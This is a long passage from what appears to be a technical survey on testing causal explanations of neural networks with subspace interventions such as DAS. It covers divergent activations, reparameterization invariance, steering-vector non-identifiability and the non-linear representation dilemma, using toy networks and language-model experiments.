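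Their experiments do show that DAS often produces effects that the network doesn't produce by itself. In six small language models, they examined 4,630 locations where a full swap had no clear positive effect. DAS found a direction with a significantly larger effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. The training loss explains much of the excess. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the swap pushes the output further toward the source's answer, even beyond what a full swap achieves. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap instead, most of the excess disappeared.

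In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether DAS will use a hidden pathway if one exists. They planted small pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers don't change, but an unusual internal state can activate them. Switching them off after a swap shows how much the result depended on them.

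For three of the four pathway designs, DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she". On subject-verb agreement, the share for the same designs was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high IIA can therefore come from the wrong mechanism even in large models. But the experimenters planted these pathways, so the results don't measure how often such pathways occur naturally.

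Liu and Chen found little sign of hidden pathways in the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons leaving their usual range. The same measure detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases that involved such neurons, but fewer than 3% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. When they barred DAS from both the direction it would normally use and the main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their usual range. The evidence so far suggests that DAS will readily exploit a hidden pathway, but how often such pathways occur in ordinary networks remains uncertain.

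### States that no input produces

The misleading swap in the three-unit network creates a state, (0.5, −0.5, 1), that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such states *divergent* and shows that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the activation vectors for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Take one vector at the far right of the disc and another at the top. Relative to the center, they are (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from one and keeping the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the center is

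√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so the new vector lies outside the disc. The researchers prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes whose sides line up with the axes avoid this problem for every possible swap. The same thing happened to neuron h₁ in the AND network, where one swap produced a vector that no input gives.

They also measured divergence in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

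Divergence is harmless if it doesn't change how later layers process the state. This happens when the change lies in directions that don't affect later layers, or when only the sign of a coordinate matters and the sign stays the same. Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behavior in situations the experimenter hasn't tested. Whether divergence is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim. Activating a normally inactive pathway may be acceptable in a method for controlling a model, but not in an explanation of how the model normally works.

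The paper illustrates both dangers with a small network that has three hidden units and assigns class A if any of them is active. The third unit is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input activates only this unit, and the network answers A as intended. In an extended version with a context value and a third class, C, the same altered state gives A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above, although no natural input with a context value below 1 leads to C. An experimenter who tests only values below 0.75 would see the intervention succeed every time.

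To reduce divergence, the researchers add a second term to the DAS loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance to a natural target

The target is the average activation vector of real inputs that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. The added term, called the *counterfactual latent loss*, measures the distance to this target using both the length of the gap and the angle between the vectors, and ε sets its weight. In the three-unit network, the target for "absent" is (0, 0, 0). The swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly, while the misleading swap ends 1.22 away. The added term would therefore favor a direction whose swap sets the third unit to zero.

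They tried this on the price-limit task with a 7-billion-parameter model. With small values of ε, divergence fell while IIA stayed about the same. On an artificial task with ten classes, they trained one alignment with the ordinary DAS loss and another with a version of the new loss alone. Divergence along the relevant dimensions was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the new loss, while IIA was above 99% for both. The new loss also did better on classes the alignment had not been trained on.

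The remedy isn't specific to harmful cases, as the researchers acknowledge, and distance from natural states can be a poor guide to harm. In the three-unit network, the misleading state is 0.71 from the nearest natural state, while swapping the third unit, which removes the signal the output uses, gives a state 1.00 away. Liu and Chen found the same pattern in language models. On the "he" or "she" task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations at the place of the swap than genuine successes were.

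They had more success with a penalty on unusual activity in later layers. For the same three designs in GPT-2 small, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine signal, nearly all of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

### Checks that separate removal from cancellation

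Several further experiments can help to decide whether a swap removed a property's signal or counteracted it:

1. Swap larger parts of the network that contain the subspace. The effect of the misleading direction disappears when we swap the plane of the first two units, and the effect of the MLP direction disappeared when Makelov and colleagues swapped all the neurons. One should try several sizes, because a full swap in the three-unit network also gives the predicted output.

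2. Find other places that still carry the property, and write the absent value there too. If the first swap removed the signal, this should change nothing. If it only cancelled the signal, the output should overshoot. In the three-unit network, also swapping the third unit turns (0.5, −0.5, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the output drops to −1. Merely detecting the property elsewhere isn't enough, because the later layers may ignore it there, as they ignore the first unit.

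3. Force later neurons back into the range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and see whether the answer survives. Returning the second unit to 0 changes the misleading swap's output back to 1, while a swap of the third unit still gives 0. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Liu and Chen's version of this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at recognizing successes that depended on planted pathways with unusual neuron values. When every neuron stayed within its range, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

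4. Trace which components normally write to the subspace. This was a large part of the case for the residual-stream direction, but it requires some independent knowledge of how the network performs the task.

5. Repeat the swap in new contexts and look at outputs other than the one used for training. A property whose signal is still present may continue to affect them, and a newly activated pathway may cause changes that the original test couldn't detect.

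## Which changes of coordinates leave the result unchanged

Subspace swaps are attractive for testing absence because they seem basis-free, a term that can mean two things. DAS is clearly basis-free in the sense that nobody has to pick neurons or dictionary features in advance. The second sense requires the result to stay the same under every *reparameterization*, a change of weights that alters the network's internal coordinates but not its outputs. A claim about absence must be basis-free in this second sense to describe what the network computes rather than how its weights store it.

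DAS can rotate its subspace to any angle, but it always keeps the part of the base input's activation vector that is perpendicular to that subspace in the neuron basis. A reparameterization can change which vectors are perpendicular, so it can also change the result of the intervention.

### What a reparameterization does to a swap

Suppose we rewrite a network so that it stores h̃ = Ah + **t** where it used to store h. Here A is an invertible matrix and **t** is a fixed vector. We also adjust the next layer to undo the change, so the outputs stay the same. To express the old swap in the new coordinates, we apply A and **t** to the swapped vector h′:

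h̃′ = A(I − P)h_base + APh_source + **t**

Substituting h = A⁻¹(h̃ − **t**) for both inputs makes every **t** cancel, which leaves

h̃′ = (I − Q)h̃_base + Qh̃_source, where Q = APA⁻¹

This has the same form as before, with Q in place of P. Four kinds of change then have different consequences:

- A new basis inside the subspace leaves P itself unchanged, as shown earlier. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a warning from this: evidence for a subspace doesn't justify giving meanings to individual directions within it.
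- A shift by **t** drops out, although it can change what zero ablation does.
- A rotation or reflection has A⁻¹ = Aᵀ, so Q = APAᵀ. This matrix equals its own transpose, which makes it a perpendicular projection like P. DAS can therefore find the same swap in the new coordinates, and the best possible IIA is the same.
- A general invertible A still gives a projection, because Q² = AP²A⁻¹ = Q. But Q usually differs from its transpose, which makes the projection *oblique*.

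Two subspaces define an oblique projection. One contains the changes that the swap can write, and the other contains the differences between base and source that it ignores. The first determines the second only when the projection is perpendicular, so in general we have to specify both. For example, to write "no negation" and leave everything else unchanged, we also have to specify which directions count as everything else.

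### Shearing the AND network

The AND network shows how much this can matter. In its rotated coordinates, y₁ and y₂ equal the two inputs, and the network answers True when 1.282y₁ + 0.598y₂ − 1.8 is positive. Now let it store

z₁ = y₁ and z₂ = y₁ + y₂

This change is a *shear*: it slides points parallel to one axis and so destroys right angles. Since y₂ = z₂ − z₁, the output becomes

0.684z₁ + 0.598z₂ − 1.8

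The inputs [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] now give the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The network's output for each input is the same as before.

Let Δx₁ and Δx₂ be the source's two input values minus the base's. A swap along a single line changes the output by

a·Δx₁ + b·Δx₂

For a perpendicular swap along the unit vector (c, s), the two coefficients are

a = (0.684c + 0.598s)(c + s) and b = (0.684c + 0.598s)s

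Two of the 16 base-source pairs are enough to rule out every such swap. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, the answer should become True, which requires 0.598 + a > 1.8, or a > 1.20. With [1, 1] as the base and [1, 0] as the source, the answer should remain True, which requires 1.879 − b > 1.8, or b < 0.08. But a exceeds 1.20 only for lines between about 29 and 58 degrees from the z₁ axis, and on those lines b is at least 0.42.

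| Swap in the sheared network | a | b | Pairs that match the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, along (1, 0) | 0.68 | 0 | 14 of 16 |
| Perpendicular, along (0.87, 0.50) | 1.22 | 0.45 | 14 of 16 |
| Perpendicular, along (0.71, 0.71) | 1.28 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Oblique, writing along (1, 1) and ignoring (0, 1) | 1.28 | 0 | 16 of 16 |

No perpendicular swap succeeds on more than 14 of the 16 pairs, because the pair with base [0, 1] and source [1, 0] fails on every line. The shear therefore lowers the best IIA from 100% to 87.5% without changing any of the network's answers. The two lines that reach 14 fail only on swaps that should write "present", as neuron h₁ did in the original network.

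The last row is the original swap in its new coordinates. For the shear, Q sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, z₁), so the swap adds the difference in z₁ between source and base to both coordinates. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), it produces (1, 2), the network's own vector for [1, 1]. The perpendicular swap along the same line moves only half as far, to (0.5, 1.5), and the answer stays False.

### The group-action framework

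Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that researchers state, with every claim about a network's internal representations, which reparameterizations should leave the result unchanged. They describe these reparameterizations as a *group*, a set of transformations that one can combine and reverse. A complete claim has four parts: the group G of changes that count as mere redescription, the kind of object under study, the procedure F that finds the object, and the property P asserted of it.

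For every transformation g in G, and with φ as the network's representation and m as an object of the chosen kind, they require

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m)

The first condition means that changing the coordinates of the activations and then running the procedure gives the same object as running the procedure and then changing the coordinates of the object. The second means that changing coordinates doesn't affect whether the property holds.

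In DAS, the object is a swap, the procedure is the search, and the property might be "IIA is at least 99%". The property meets its condition under any invertible linear map, because the redescribed swap produces exactly the same outputs. The search fails its condition under the shear. The swap it should return still exists, but that swap is now oblique, and the search considers only perpendicular ones.

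Yao and colleagues require G to include every function-preserving change of coordinates that the architecture allows where the researcher reads the activations. If a claim fails under one of these changes, it isn't about the function the network computes.

In the AND network, any invertible change of coordinates leaves the result unchanged, because there is no non-linearity between the hidden layer and the final sum. If we multiply the hidden vector by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹, the two changes cancel. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this *gauge freedom*, a physics term for the freedom to change coordinates without changing anything observable. When Cain did this to a trained digit classifier, all its predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of the nearest neighbors among its hidden vectors changed.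 The argument requires the next step to be linear, which it often isn't in large networks.

### What the architecture allows

The available changes differ between parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

| Where the experimenter swaps | Changes that preserve the function | Do perpendicular swaps stay perpendicular? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | reordering coordinates and flipping signs; any rotation once the gains are merged into nearby weights | yes |
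| Residual stream with LayerNorm | reordering and one overall sign flip; rotations that preserve the mean once the gains are merged | yes |
| ReLU neurons | reordering and a separate positive scaling of each neuron | not in general |
| Queries and keys | any invertible map, with the opposite change to the other side | not in general |
| Queries and keys with rotary position embeddings | rotating and separately scaling pairs of coordinates | not in general |

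The restrictions in the residual stream come from normalization layers, which rescale each activation vector to a standard size and multiply every coordinate by a learned gain. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which rotations don't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a permitted rotation has to preserve that average. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that unequal gains rule out rotations that mix coordinates, unless one first merges the gains into neighboring weights. The theorem covers changes of a particular form, and two networks could still compute the same function in unrelated ways.

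All of these residual-stream changes are rotations or reflections, so perpendicular swaps stay perpendicular under them. This gives DAS an advantage over methods that treat each coordinate separately. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) studied a method that shuffles each coordinate to estimate how many dimensions matter, then uses those dimensions to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. Across five language models, function-preserving rotations changed a median of 26% of those judgments, while repeating the method with new random shuffles changed none of 1,200.

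The negation result in BERT is safe from this problem because Geiger and colleagues swapped part of the residual stream in a network with LayerNorm. The equality result is vulnerable because they found its "match" variables in a layer of ReLU neurons, where one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. Suppose a swap changes the component along (1, 1) and leaves the component along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) unchanged. After we double the first neuron, these directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, not 0, so they are no longer perpendicular.

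Swapping whole neurons gives the same result after this rescaling, because the rescaling doesn't change the direction of any neuron's axis. In a ReLU layer, a method restricted to the neuron basis can therefore be more robust to reparameterization than one that isn't.

Rescaling is exact for ReLU because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) notes that it fails for GELU, a smoother alternative. In SwiGLU layers, which multiply one set of values by another, rescaling is also exact for the set that doesn't pass through the non-linear function.

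An attention head allows much more freedom. It compares a *query* vector from one position with a *key* vector from another by multiplying matching entries and adding the products to get a score. With query (1, 2) and key (3, 1), the score is 5. If we double the query's first entry and halve the key's, giving (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), the score is still 5. More generally, we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the transpose of its inverse without changing any score.

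This change doesn't affect the residual stream, which is why Yao and colleagues insist on specifying where the activations are read. Rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating pairs of coordinates, reduce the freedom to change coordinates but still allow each pair to be scaled separately. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom for the *value* vectors, the information that a head passes on. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) stresses that such continuous symmetries are exact only for linear parts like these, and that biases and LayerNorm restrict them elsewhere.

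An absence that DAS locates in queries or keys therefore depends more on one set of weights than an absence it locates in the residual stream. Choosing the residual stream also helped against the misleading pathways in the previous section, but for a different reason.

### Letting the search use oblique swaps

An obvious remedy is to search over all invertible linear maps, which Geiger and colleagues' definition of the intervention already covers. In later work, Mueller and colleagues and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* search only over orthogonal maps, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* allows a general invertible matrix.

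*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) shows a drawback of the wider search in small recurrent networks. The researchers trained the networks to read some number of tokens and then produce the same number. They compared two programs that solve this task. One keeps a single count that goes up during reading and down during production. The other keeps a separate count for each phase and stops when the two are equal.

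In networks that used the same token in both phases, IIA was fairly low for both programs when the map had to be orthogonal. With a more flexible invertible linear map, it rose above 95% for both. The programs are conceptually different, but the single count is the difference between the two counts, and a linear map can convert one description into the other. Even with the flexible map, another program reached only 72.2% and 89.4% in networks trained on two versions of the task.

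The researchers explain that an oblique map can define each variable partly in terms of the others, so they don't conclude from the higher score that these networks have a separate variable for the count. In a test of absence, "negation absent" could then include part of what the causal model assigns to another variable.

Requiring the map to be orthogonal may lower IIA less in large networks. On another version of the task, wider versions of the recurrent networks had higher IIA with an orthogonal map. The researchers speculate that two variables are more likely to be perpendicular when there are more dimensions.

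### Choosing right angles from the data

A different remedy is to keep perpendicular swaps but take the definition of "perpendicular" from something that moves with the coordinates. An *inner product* is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. In the sheared network, the oblique swap becomes perpendicular if we measure squared length as

z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²

This is the original y₁² + y₂² written in the new coordinates. Restricting the maps to orthogonal ones therefore means choosing an inner product, and the usual choice is the one in which the neuron basis is orthonormal.

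Cain discusses *whitening*, which transforms activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If we whiten a network's activations before and after reparameterizing it by any invertible linear map, the two whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, so DAS would have the same best score in both. When the four inputs to the AND network are equally common, whitening around the mean also restores the right angle between y₁ and y₂, so DAS can find the perfect swap again.

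Whitening removes the dependence on the weights, but it makes the result depend on which inputs we collect. Suppose each property is present in half the inputs, but they occur together in only an eighth of them. y₁ and y₂ are then correlated in the data, and no perpendicular swap in the whitened coordinates matches all 16 pairs.

### Does training settle the coordinates?

Nobody trained the sheared network, and the right angles in the network that training did produce are as real as its other properties. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say that a claim based on those angles is about that network's weights and the procedure that produced them. The claim has to hold across training runs before anyone extends it to networks that perform the task in general. Geiger and colleagues used three random starts, but these test only the search, because the trained network was the same each time.

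Training favors some coordinates over others, partly because of the optimizer. Kim shows this by doubling a query matrix and halving the matching key matrix. The network still computes the same function, but the query gradient halves and the key gradient doubles. The Adam optimizer mostly cancels these changes in gradient size, so its updates are about as large as in the original network. Relative to the weights, the updates are then too small for the query matrix and too large for the key matrix to keep the two networks equivalent, and they begin to compute different functions.

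Kim proves that no standard optimizer avoids this problem when both versions use the same learning rate. In a language model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaling pairs of matrices partway through training barely changed the validation loss at first, but by the end of training it had raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 3.78.

The case for trained coordinates is stronger in a simpler setting. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function while the similarities between their activation vectors are nearly uncorrelated. But under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm leaves only one possible pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts according to its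 contribution to the output. If training reliably favored small weights in this way, right angles in the trained coordinates would carry information about the computation. Whether it does so in large models would have to be tested separately.

Theiss and colleagues also consider changes that no invertible map of one activation space can express, such as adding a neuron with no outgoing weights. The first unit in the previous section's three-unit network was such a neuron. Removing it changes no output but eliminates the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so DAS can find that direction only when the neuron is present.

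*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a more general result for the last layer before the output. Under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, models with the same behavior have representations at that layer that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A claim about oblique swaps there would then hold for all of these models, but a claim about perpendicular swaps might not.

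### Different directions with the same effect

Even with the weights and coordinates fixed, more than one direction may give outputs that match the causal model, as in the original AND network, where a range of lines worked. *Causality is Key* distinguishes finding a mechanism that produces an effect from showing that it is the only one. In the sheared network, a swap that reads z₁ as before but writes along (1, k) instead of (1, 1) matches the causal model on all 16 pairs for every k between about 0.87 and 1.87.

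Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change a model's behavior. For small changes, the effect on the output scores is approximately J**v**, where **v** is the added vector and the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate. If J**u** = 0 for some other vector **u**, then

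J(**v** + **u**) = J**v**

Adding **u** therefore makes no difference to the output, and infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The same holds for swaps, because a swap along a line also adds a vector, whose size is determined by the base and the source. However, rotating the line of a perpendicular swap changes both what the swap reads and what it writes.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with steering vectors for five traits such as formality and sentiment. Adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector hardly changed how strongly automatic classifiers detected the trait, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The experiments also compared two methods of finding a steering vector. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but the classifier scores differed by only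 0.19 standard deviations.

However, similar classifier scores are weak evidence that two interventions are equivalent. Two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect on the trait. The models' raw output scores did change. For truthfulness in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a distance of 118, while the original steering had moved them by 113. A vector with J**u** = 0 would have moved them by nearly nothing, so these perturbations can't be examples of the exact equivalence in the proof. They show that many directions can score alike on a coarse measure of behavior, and IIA is also a coarse measure.

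## Non-linear maps that can fit any algorithm

The searches described so far use linear maps, which can turn or slant a subspace but always leave it flat. A *non-linear* map can also bend it. If φ is any invertible function that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates, a swap becomes

h′ = φ⁻¹((I − E) φ(h_base) + E φ(h_source))

where E, as before, selects the k coordinates to swap. If φ is a rotation, this is an ordinary subspace swap.

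A search over curved maps should be more thorough and depend less on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. But if researchers allow every invertible map, a perfect IIA can't be used to tell whether an absence mattered. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, proves that nearly any network then matches any causal model that solves its task.

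### Reasons to allow curved maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. That class could contain only linear functions, or it could contain all functions. Researchers have mostly chosen linear maps because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode information in flat subspaces.

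Some networks don't fit this hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the size of the vector along that direction. If the symbol A occurs twice, both occurrences share one direction. An experimenter who copied in a new value along that direction to encode "no A in first place" would also disturb the second A.

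The case for non-linear maps is weaker for large language models. Some of these models encode the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear method can swap the whole plane. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model encodes non-linearly. That isn't strong evidence that none exists, because researchers assumed a linear encoding in most of the language-model studies the three list.

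### The theorem and its construction

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. One can list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activation vector.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that clearly produces it.
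4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the causal model a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every causal model that solves the task has an alignment map for which all swaps between real inputs give the predicted answer (Theorem 1).

The proof builds the map in two steps. The first step assigns a unique number in each new coordinate to every activation vector that an input can produce. There are always enough numbers because the set of inputs is countable and the set of real numbers is not. Each coordinate alone then identifies the entire input, so it determines the value of every variable in the causal model.

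The second step deals with the swaps. Unless the two inputs are the same, taking one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base gives a combination that no input produces, so the first step has not matched it to an activation vector. The combination identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the causal model's answer. The map sends the combination to an unused activation vector from which the network gives that answer. Such a vector is always available because all vectors close enough to one that clearly produces an answer produce it too.

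### An ignored property that seems to matter

The same trick can make a property's absence appear to matter even when the network's answer doesn't depend on that property. Suppose a network has two inputs, stores them unchanged as the hidden state (x₁, x₂), and answers True if x₂ is above 0.5, whatever the value of x₁. Someone proposes that it answers True because the first property is absent. Their causal model has one variable, V₁, and outputs True when V₁ is absent.

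We can number the four inputs and use each number twice as the new coordinates:

| Input [x₁, x₂] | New coordinates | Network | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | (1, 1) | False | True |
| [0, 1] | (2, 2) | True | True |
| [1, 0] | (3, 3) | False | False |
| [1, 1] | (4, 4) | True | False |

If the base is [1, 0] and the source is [0, 1], swapping the first new coordinate gives (2, 3). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they represent. We choose (23, 5), from which the network outputs True. More generally, if j is the source's number and i is the base's, we send (j, i) to (10j + i, 5) when the source lacks the first property and to (10j + i, −5) when it has the property. These 12 combinations go to 12 different hidden states, and a single smooth invertible map of the plane can make all these assignments.

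Every swap between two different inputs now matches the causal model, whether it writes "absent" or "present". In the other four pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the network's own answers count. Two of those are right, which makes the IIA 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. With N inputs and all pairs equally common, the same construction gives

IIA = 1 − (1 − accuracy)/N

A network that is right half the time would score 99.95% on 1,000 inputs, so the fifth assumption matters very little in practice. The map itself computes the causal model's answer, and the network only turns a 5 or a −5 into True or False.

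No linear swap can do this. When the base and the source agree on the first property, the result of a linear swap depends only on their second properties, so it is the same whether both inputs have the first property or both lack it. The causal model requires opposite answers in those two cases. Half of the eight pairs that agree on the first property must therefore fail, and IIA can't exceed 75%. Some oblique swaps reach 75%, so restricting the maps to linear ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

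### Experiments with reversible networks

Even when a suitable map exists, gradient descent may not be able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map. With the identity map, DAS keeps the neuron basis and searches for groups of neurons. The linear map is orthogonal, as in standard DAS. The non-linear map is a *reversible network*, which splits the vector in half and alternately adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes this, so the map is always invertible.

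They first trained small three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the "match" variables fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiment. With reversible networks as the maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. So whether the third layer appears to keep the two comparisons separate depends on the choice of map. On untrained networks, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

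One causal model, whose only variable is the identity of the first shape, stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. A reversible network trained on only 1,000 pairs scored over 99% on those pairs, but with 1.28 million training pairs it never got above 55%, even on the pairs it was trained on.

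The equality network had not discarded the shapes, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activation vector. But in the first layer, the closest vectors with the same "match" values were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for vectors with different "match" values. Separating such close vectors probably takes a more complex map. The identity of the first shape may therefore still be present but hard to extract, which weakens the conclusion from the earlier failed search that an equality network represents only whether the shapes match.

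Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The input was three pairs of shapes. If A, B and C stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the right answer is

(A and B) or (B and C)

which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". One program computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately, while the other computes B and "A or C". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first program's variables in its second layer and another to hold the second program's variables there.

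With linear maps, each network matched its own program perfectly at that layer. The IIA for the rival program was about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With reversible networks as the maps, the difference between the programs almost disappeared, and in the second network both programs had a perfect IIA. An experimenter could conclude that the first network answers False because a variable for B is absent, although its training gave it variables for "A and B" and "B and C" instead.

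### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Their causal model has one variable, which represents whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. They swapped half the dimensions in a middle layer and compared only the probabilities of the two names, so guessing would score about 50%.

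Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as the maps, IIA was near-perfect in untrained models of every size. The maps also worked on the trained versions of the two smaller models, which can't do the task, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract. When they repeated the experiment on five training runs of the largest model, they found no good map for one run, even though that model had learned the task.

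The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Its IIA with a linear map roughly followed its accuracy and came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was near-perfect at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training.

The linear result seems more likely to reflect something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

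### The trade-off between invariance and content

The theorem sets a limit on how far a verdict can be independent of coordinates. Suppose we accept a claim about absence if some allowed map φ gives a perfect IIA. We then rewrite the network so that it stores g(h) instead of h, where g is invertible. The map that first undoes g and then applies φ performs exactly the same swaps as before. To guarantee that the verdict survives, we must allow this map too:

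if φ is allowed, then φ ∘ g⁻¹ must be allowed

The symbol ∘ means we apply the function on the right first. Without this rule, the verdict might still hold, but only if another allowed map happened to fit.

Now suppose we want the verdict to survive every invertible change. Let φ be one allowed map and ψ any other invertible map. If we choose g = ψ⁻¹ ∘ φ, then

φ ∘ g⁻¹ = φ ∘ φ⁻¹ ∘ ψ = ψ

so ψ must be allowed as well. This holds for every ψ, so all invertible maps are allowed and the theorem applies. The verdict no longer depends on the coordinates, but it is "yes" for every causal model that solves the task.

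| Allowed maps | Changes that can't alter the verdict | A hypothesis that can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | reordering neurons or relabeling each neuron's values | "match" variables in the first layer of the equality network |
| Orthogonal maps | shifts, rotations and reflections | the two properties in the sheared AND network |
| Invertible linear maps | the above, plus stretches and shears | the ignored property in the example above |
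| All invertible maps | every invertible change | none that solves the task, under the theorem's assumptions |

Researchers don't have to allow the maps in the last row. Yao and colleagues require only that a claim hold under the changes that the architecture allows. If rotations and reflections are the only such changes in a residual stream, orthogonal maps are enough to satisfy this requirement.

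In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) identify another limit on which maps to allow. They assume that each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates, and conclude that any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, always preserves this, along with a reordering of the coordinates. In the AND network, for example, swapping y₁ has the same effect if y₁ is replaced with its cube.

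Coordinate changes that mix blocks can break this structure. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two on-off variables, in which the first new coordinate is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they agree, and the second is still x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first. This has the same effect as before, but it no longer writes a fixed value for "absent". Some claims still hold when blocks are mixed, so the theorem is about what researchers can guarantee in advance. It also takes the blocks as given, although finding the right block is the hard part of testing an absence.

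### What the theorem leaves standing

The assumptions offer only limited protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second if we ignore rounding, so their layers lose no information. ReLU layers and very narrow layers can violate it. If a layer has the same activation vector with and without a property, there is no difference to copy, so no map can make the property's absence matter there. The third assumption can fail when a model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word.

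Geiger, Harding and Icard give the most developed reply, which connects the theorem to an older debate about what makes a physical system a computer. Putnam and Searle argued that if we can match physical states to program states however we like, nearly anything implements nearly any program. Chalmers answered that the match must also preserve the causal relations among the system's parts. The theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's triviality argument, because the swaps meet Chalmers's causal requirement and the result is still trivial.

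Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this conclusion. They think a map that gives perfect control over a network's answers shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child solves the equality task by comparing two "same or different" judgments, and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

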